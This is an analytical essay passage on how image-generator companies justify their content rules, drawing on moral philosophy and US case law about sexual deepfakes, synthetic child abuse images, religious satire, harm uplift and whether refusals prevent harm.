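Suppose a man makes a sexual deepfake of a colleague, and some technology guarantees that she will never find out and that nobody else will ever see it. The philosopher Carl Öhman uses a case like this to pose a puzzle. He thinks most people would say that the man does something wrong, but that a private sexual fantasy about her is normally permissible. Given those guarantees, though, it is hard to find a morally relevant difference between the two.

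Öhman concludes that a sexual deepfake and a sexual fantasy don't differ when considered in isolation, and that the difference appears only when we consider sexual deepfakes as a social practice. Men make most of them, mostly of women, and the practice helps to reduce women as a group to sexual objects. He doesn't think sexual fantasizing in general has this effect, though the content of some fantasies may be objectionable.

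This answer suits companies better than individuals, because a company has to choose one rule for millions of users and so always decides about the practice as a whole. But it also implies that a sexual deepfake of George W. Bush is less objectionable than one of the actress Jennifer Lawrence, a comparison Öhman makes himself. The six providers' rules protect men and women equally, which suggests that they are based on the wrong done to the individual.

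Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, describe such a wrong, "virtual domination", in which someone who makes a sexual deepfake turns a real person into a digital toy that performs whatever acts they order. Kirkpatrick, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that deepfakes can wrong people without harming them, by usurping their authority over their own image. Either account could explain why the man wrongs his colleague even if she never finds out. Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, also argues that the central harm lies in making and circulating the images without consent, rather than in deceiving viewers. The providers' bans on non-consensual sexual images don't depend on deception either, since they apply even to labelled images.

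People's authority over their own image needs some limit. A watercolour of friends on holiday, painted without their permission, also uses their image, but hardly anyone would call that wrong. The philosopher Adrienne de Ruiter suggests a narrower test. She argues that deepfakes are morally suspect but not wrong in themselves, and that three things matter: whether the person would object to the portrayal, whether it deceives viewers, and what its maker intends. OpenAI's likeness clause covers deception and, by requiring consent, the person's objections, but not intent. Google's impersonation rule covers deception and intent but not the person's objections.

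### Fakes that nobody believes

Rini and Cohen also argue that a fake can harm someone even if everybody knows it is fake. They call this "illocutionary harm", which happens when someone illegitimately forces another person to say something. They retell a legend, almost certainly false, in which Lyndon Johnson wants to spread a rumour that an opponent has sex with pigs, just to make him deny it. A fake video would put far more pressure on the opponent than a rumour, and he might have to call a press conference to deny it even if nobody believed it.

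OpenAI's likeness clause doesn't cover this harm, because it applies only to pictures that could confuse viewers about what is authentic. The omission may be wise. A good political cartoon can also force a minister to answer an awkward question, and most people consider that pressure legitimate. A company that tried to prevent illocutionary harm would have to distinguish it from legitimate pressure, which is much harder than judging whether a picture looks like a photograph.

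Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, argues that even convincing fakes have limited power to do major political harm in liberal democracies with sophisticated news media, though he doesn't claim they are harmless. His argument weakens the deception principle's reason for refusing the fake handshake, but not the politician's own complaint about it.

Outside those conditions, even a crude fake can do serious harm. In 2016, someone made Basuki Tjahaja Purnama, then governor of Jakarta, seem to criticise the Koran by cutting a single word from a video of one of his speeches. Rini and Cohen recount that he lost the governorship and went to prison for blasphemy.

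### Images of children who do not exist

American courts have considered whether an image can be harmful when it shows nobody real. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court let states ban sexual images of real children even if the images weren't legally obscene, because producing them involves abuse, circulating them harms the child again, and selling them gives people a motive to make more. In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban to images that only appear to show a minor.

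The Court struck down this extension in 2002. According to MTSU's *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, an encyclopedia entry, Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the law banned speech that "records no crime and creates no victims by its production". The US Supreme Court's *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) also objected that a single explicit scene could lead to severe punishment whatever the merit of the whole film. The government had offered several arguments that didn't depend on harm to a depicted child, and the Court rejected them all:

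| The government's argument | The Court's reply |
|---|---|
| Abusers could use the images to seduce children | They could also use cartoons or candy |
| The images encourage abusers | The connection is too remote |
| A ban would help to shrink the market for images of real abuse | Fictional images would be more likely to replace real ones |
| Fictional images make real ones harder to prosecute | The state can't suppress lawful speech to reach unlawful speech |

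Changes since the ruling have weakened the reply about prosecution the most. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who dissented in part, would have let Congress ban images that were virtually indistinguishable from those of real children, and AI models can now produce such images. *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026), an article from the National Association of Attorneys General, notes that the national clearinghouse received about 36.2 million reports in 2023. If investigators can't tell which images are real, they may spend time searching for children who don't exist.

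Congress responded to the 2002 ruling with a narrower law against obscene images of minors, whether or not the minor exists. In August 2026, a federal appeals court upheld a trial judge's dismissal of a charge under that law for possessing obscene AI images at home, as reported in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). The government alleges that Anderegg used Stable Diffusion on his laptop to make hundreds of images and sent some to a minor. The appeals court based its decision on a 1969 Supreme Court ruling that people may keep obscene material at home. Anderegg still faces charges of producing and distributing the images and of sending them to a minor. Two of the three judges said they would welcome new guidance from the Supreme Court.

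The exception for possession at home is narrow. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, a jury had convicted a man of receiving obscene anime images of children. Another appeals court rejected his argument that the First Amendment protected the images because the children were fictional.

*Ashcroft* applies the depicted-person principle to criminal law, and its reasoning doesn't support the providers' bans on images of invented children. But the First Amendment limits the government, not companies like OpenAI, which may act on a risk that is too uncertain to justify a prison sentence. The companies also have a legal reason for these bans. A hosted generator makes each image on the company's computers and sends it to a customer, which is much closer to production and distribution than to possession at home.

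### Why guard against religious satire?

The depicted-person principle has trouble explaining why OpenAI's September 2026 system card lists religious figures and religious satire among the categories the company's filters should guard against. A user might ask ChatGPT for a cartoon of Moses receiving the Ten Commandments on a tablet computer, but Moses, if he existed, died thousands of years ago. Ganesha, a Hindu god, can't be asked for consent either. A cartoon of a living pope does show a real person, but OpenAI's likeness clause permits it because nobody would mistake it for a photograph.

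Mill's reasoning about a similar case weakens the alternative argument that the cartoon harms believers. He considered a mostly Muslim country that bans pork because the majority finds it disgusting, and argued that even sincere disgust doesn't entitle the majority to control other people's personal choices. Feinberg's standards also give little reason to refuse a cartoon in a private chat, though they might give some reason to keep it off a public page.

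Adobe's rule is more defensible. It bars "highly offensive content that attacks or dehumanizes a group" on grounds that include religion. This prohibits a cartoon that compares Jews to vermin, but apparently not a joke about Moses and the tablets.

OpenAI may intend something similar. The list appears in a footnote about a catch-all test category, which also includes attempts to bypass the safeguards, so it probably isn't a carefully drafted rule. OpenAI's usage policy doesn't mention religion.

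Commercial exposure could also explain the listing, because OpenAI sells its products around the world and blasphemy is a crime in some large countries, as Purnama's imprisonment shows. But OpenAI could block such cartoons just in the countries where they are illegal, as X did with some bikini pictures, and the footnote doesn't limit the category to particular countries.

### How much help does a picture give?

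A formula makes the idea of uplift more precise. If P₁ is the probability that a user causes a certain harm with the tool, P₀ is the probability without it and S is the severity of the harm, then:

uplift = (P₁ − P₀) × S

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a would-be gunsmith has a 30% chance of making a working pistol from a library book, and a 32% chance with a generated diagram as well. If the severity is 10, the uplift is 0.02 × 10, or 0.2. Suppose also that a clear infographic raises a novice's chance of making a deadly toxin from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. The increase is tiny, but if the severity is 100,000, the uplift is 2, ten times as much as for the pistol. So a company can reasonably check every image for biological risks even if almost none of them would help anyone cause harm.

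Whether a request should be allowed also depends on who is asking. OpenAI lets specific partners do some things that its usage policy otherwise prohibits, case by case and with safeguards. The same diagram is less likely to lead to harm if it goes to a laboratory the company has vetted than if it goes to a stranger.

In practice, nobody can measure these probabilities well. P₀ is the hardest to measure because it requires guessing what people would have done if the company had refused.

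### Does refusing achieve anything?

Critics of refusals argue that P₀ is nearly as high as P₁. People can download Stable Diffusion or open Photoshop, so a refusal mostly inconveniences honest users. The Anderegg case supports this, since no refusal by ChatGPT or Gemini could have stopped someone running a model on his own laptop. The Purnama case also supports it, because the video edit that lost him his office didn't require AI.

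But the same case shows how much skill and effort it can take to do without the tool. According to the court's account, reproduced by Law.co, Anderegg is a software engineer with a background in AI. The government says that he installed the model, added software components and refined his results with prompts that excluded unwanted features. Few people who would type one spiteful sentence would go to so much trouble, and P₀ measures what they would do without the tool, not what they could do. Rini and Cohen similarly note that film studios could already put one person's face on another's body in video, but deepfakes made this much cheaper and faster.

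Suppose 1,000 office workers are briefly tempted to make a fake nude of a colleague. If 300 would do it by typing a sentence but only 40 would look for another tool, an image generator that refuses prevents 260 pictures, even though all 1,000 could have found the other tool. Ease of use may make a large difference in practice too. Websites that turn photos of people into fake nudes existed before the Grok scandal, but Grok produced far more sexualised images per hour than they did once people could get one by replying to a post.

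The alternatives are also getting easier to use. In *Letter to X re Nudify Apps*, US senator Ossoff (2026) warns Elon Musk that such apps have become more common and accessible, and cites reports that X has facilitated their use. As the apps spread, P₀ rises, and a refusal by a mainstream image generator prevents less harm.

Another reply is that a company may refuse to make a fake nude of someone because it doesn't want to be the one that does it, even if the refusal doesn't prevent the image. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job in a weapons laboratory. If George turns it down, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Williams thought George's own objection to the work still mattered. Not wanting to take part is a better reason for refusing a fake nude than for refusing a gun diagram, because a refusal meant only to prevent shootings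 is pointless if it prevents none.

### Contradictions and differences between products

A company can have different rules for different products without contradicting itself if the products differ in a way that matters to the principle behind the rules, such as who sees the images or how realistic they are.

| Company | Difference | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe | Bars all graphic violence in its marketing tools, but only glorifying it elsewhere | Reasonable if advertisers seldom need gore |
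| Adobe | Bars artists' names in prompts for stock images, but not in general | Reasonable, because businesses buy the images to use commercially |
| OpenAI | Sora required public figures to opt in, while the 2025 rules for still images let them opt out | Reasonable at first, but less so as still images become more realistic |
| OpenAI | In 2025, required consent to turn a president's portrait into a cartoon, but not to request the same cartoon by name | Contradictory, because the product and the result are the same |
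| X | In January 2026, blocked some bikini pictures only where they were illegal | Contradictory if the aim was to protect the person shown |

OpenAI's usage policy lets users request erotic nudes, but its system aims not to make them. The two don't contradict each other, because a company can decline a request without punishing the person who made it. The rule guarding against religious satire is harder to reconcile with the principle of preventing real-world harm set out in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. Both concern image generation in ChatGPT, so a difference between products can't explain the conflict.

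Another Adobe content policy makes exceptions for documentary, educational, newsworthy and fine-art images, including anatomy diagrams and photographs that have appeared in museums. Adobe's generative AI guidelines don't mention an exception for art. The difference is partly justified, because a museum has already chosen the photograph, while nobody has vouched for a newly generated nude. But that reasoning doesn't apply to anatomy diagrams, which are equally educational whether a person or a machine draws them.

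### One principle, several principles or legal exposure

The simplest explanation, that companies aim only to prevent harm, can't account for the rules on erotic nudes or religious satire if "harm" means what Mill meant. If the term also covers shocked viewers, a studio's lost licence fees and damage to the company's reputation, the explanation fits every rule, but it would also have fitted the opposite rules.

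A more promising explanation is that companies follow several principles and give some priority over others. Ranking the six candidates against one another isn't enough, because they are all reasons to refuse. They compete with the user's reasons for wanting the picture. What matters is therefore what it takes to override each concern:

| Concern | What can override it |
|---|---|
| Sexual images of minors | Nothing |
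| Detailed instructions for serious harm | Nothing, for ordinary users |
| Sexual images of real adults | Consent, at some companies |
| Deceptive likenesses | Consent at OpenAI, disclosure at Google |
| Other people's characters | A licence |
| Gore and hateful symbols | Art or teaching, at most companies |

This order predicts many of the rules, including why a teacher can get a swastika but not a recipe for nerve gas, and why a label can make a fake photograph of a senator acceptable at Google but not a fake nude. It doesn't predict why most companies refuse erotic nudes of invented adults, even for private use, but are much more relaxed about gore. Both offend some viewers, and neither harms anyone in the picture.

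Legal and commercial exposure explains that difference better, because American lawmakers have targeted pornography much more than gore. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check users' ages. Sites that don't comply face fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to Easley's *Screening Speech* (2026). The law covers only sites where more than a third of the material is sexual, so it probably doesn't apply to ChatGPT, but it gives companies a reason to stay well away from pornography.

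Sometimes the commercial reason is the work that moderation takes. GZERO Media's *Midjourney quiets down politics* quotes Midjourney's founder, David Holz, saying before the 2024 election that he didn't want to "spend all of my time trying to police political speech". When GZERO asked for a picture of Joe Biden and Donald Trump shaking hands, Midjourney refused. Blocking both men takes less work than judging whether each picture is a harmless handshake or a smear.

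Exposure can't explain everything. OpenAI and SpaceXSI face the same American laws but treat erotic images very differently. If that is because they want different customers, the explanation depends on the companies' tastes as well as on outside pressure. OpenAI also allowed swastikas in textbooks at some risk to its reputation, and kept its biological safeguard when its own tests didn't require it. The legal risk can also be smaller than it looks. OpenAI promises to cover its API customers against copyright claims, but not if they knew or should have known that an image infringed. A customer who asks for Darth Vader by name may well not be covered.

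On balance, a ranked set of principles best explains the strictest rules, and exposure explains much of the rest. Companies with very different customers all prohibit sexual images of children and fake nudes of real people who haven't consented, where the moral reasons are strongest. They disagree about nudes of invented people, gore and cartoon characters, where those reasons are weaker. This pattern isn't decisive, because the law is also strictest about sexual images of children and non-consensual nudes.

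The lawsuits over characters may provide a clearer test. If a court rules that image generators may draw Darth Vader for private use, a company that refused for fear of being sued should start allowing it, while one that refused out of respect for Disney's property should keep refusing.
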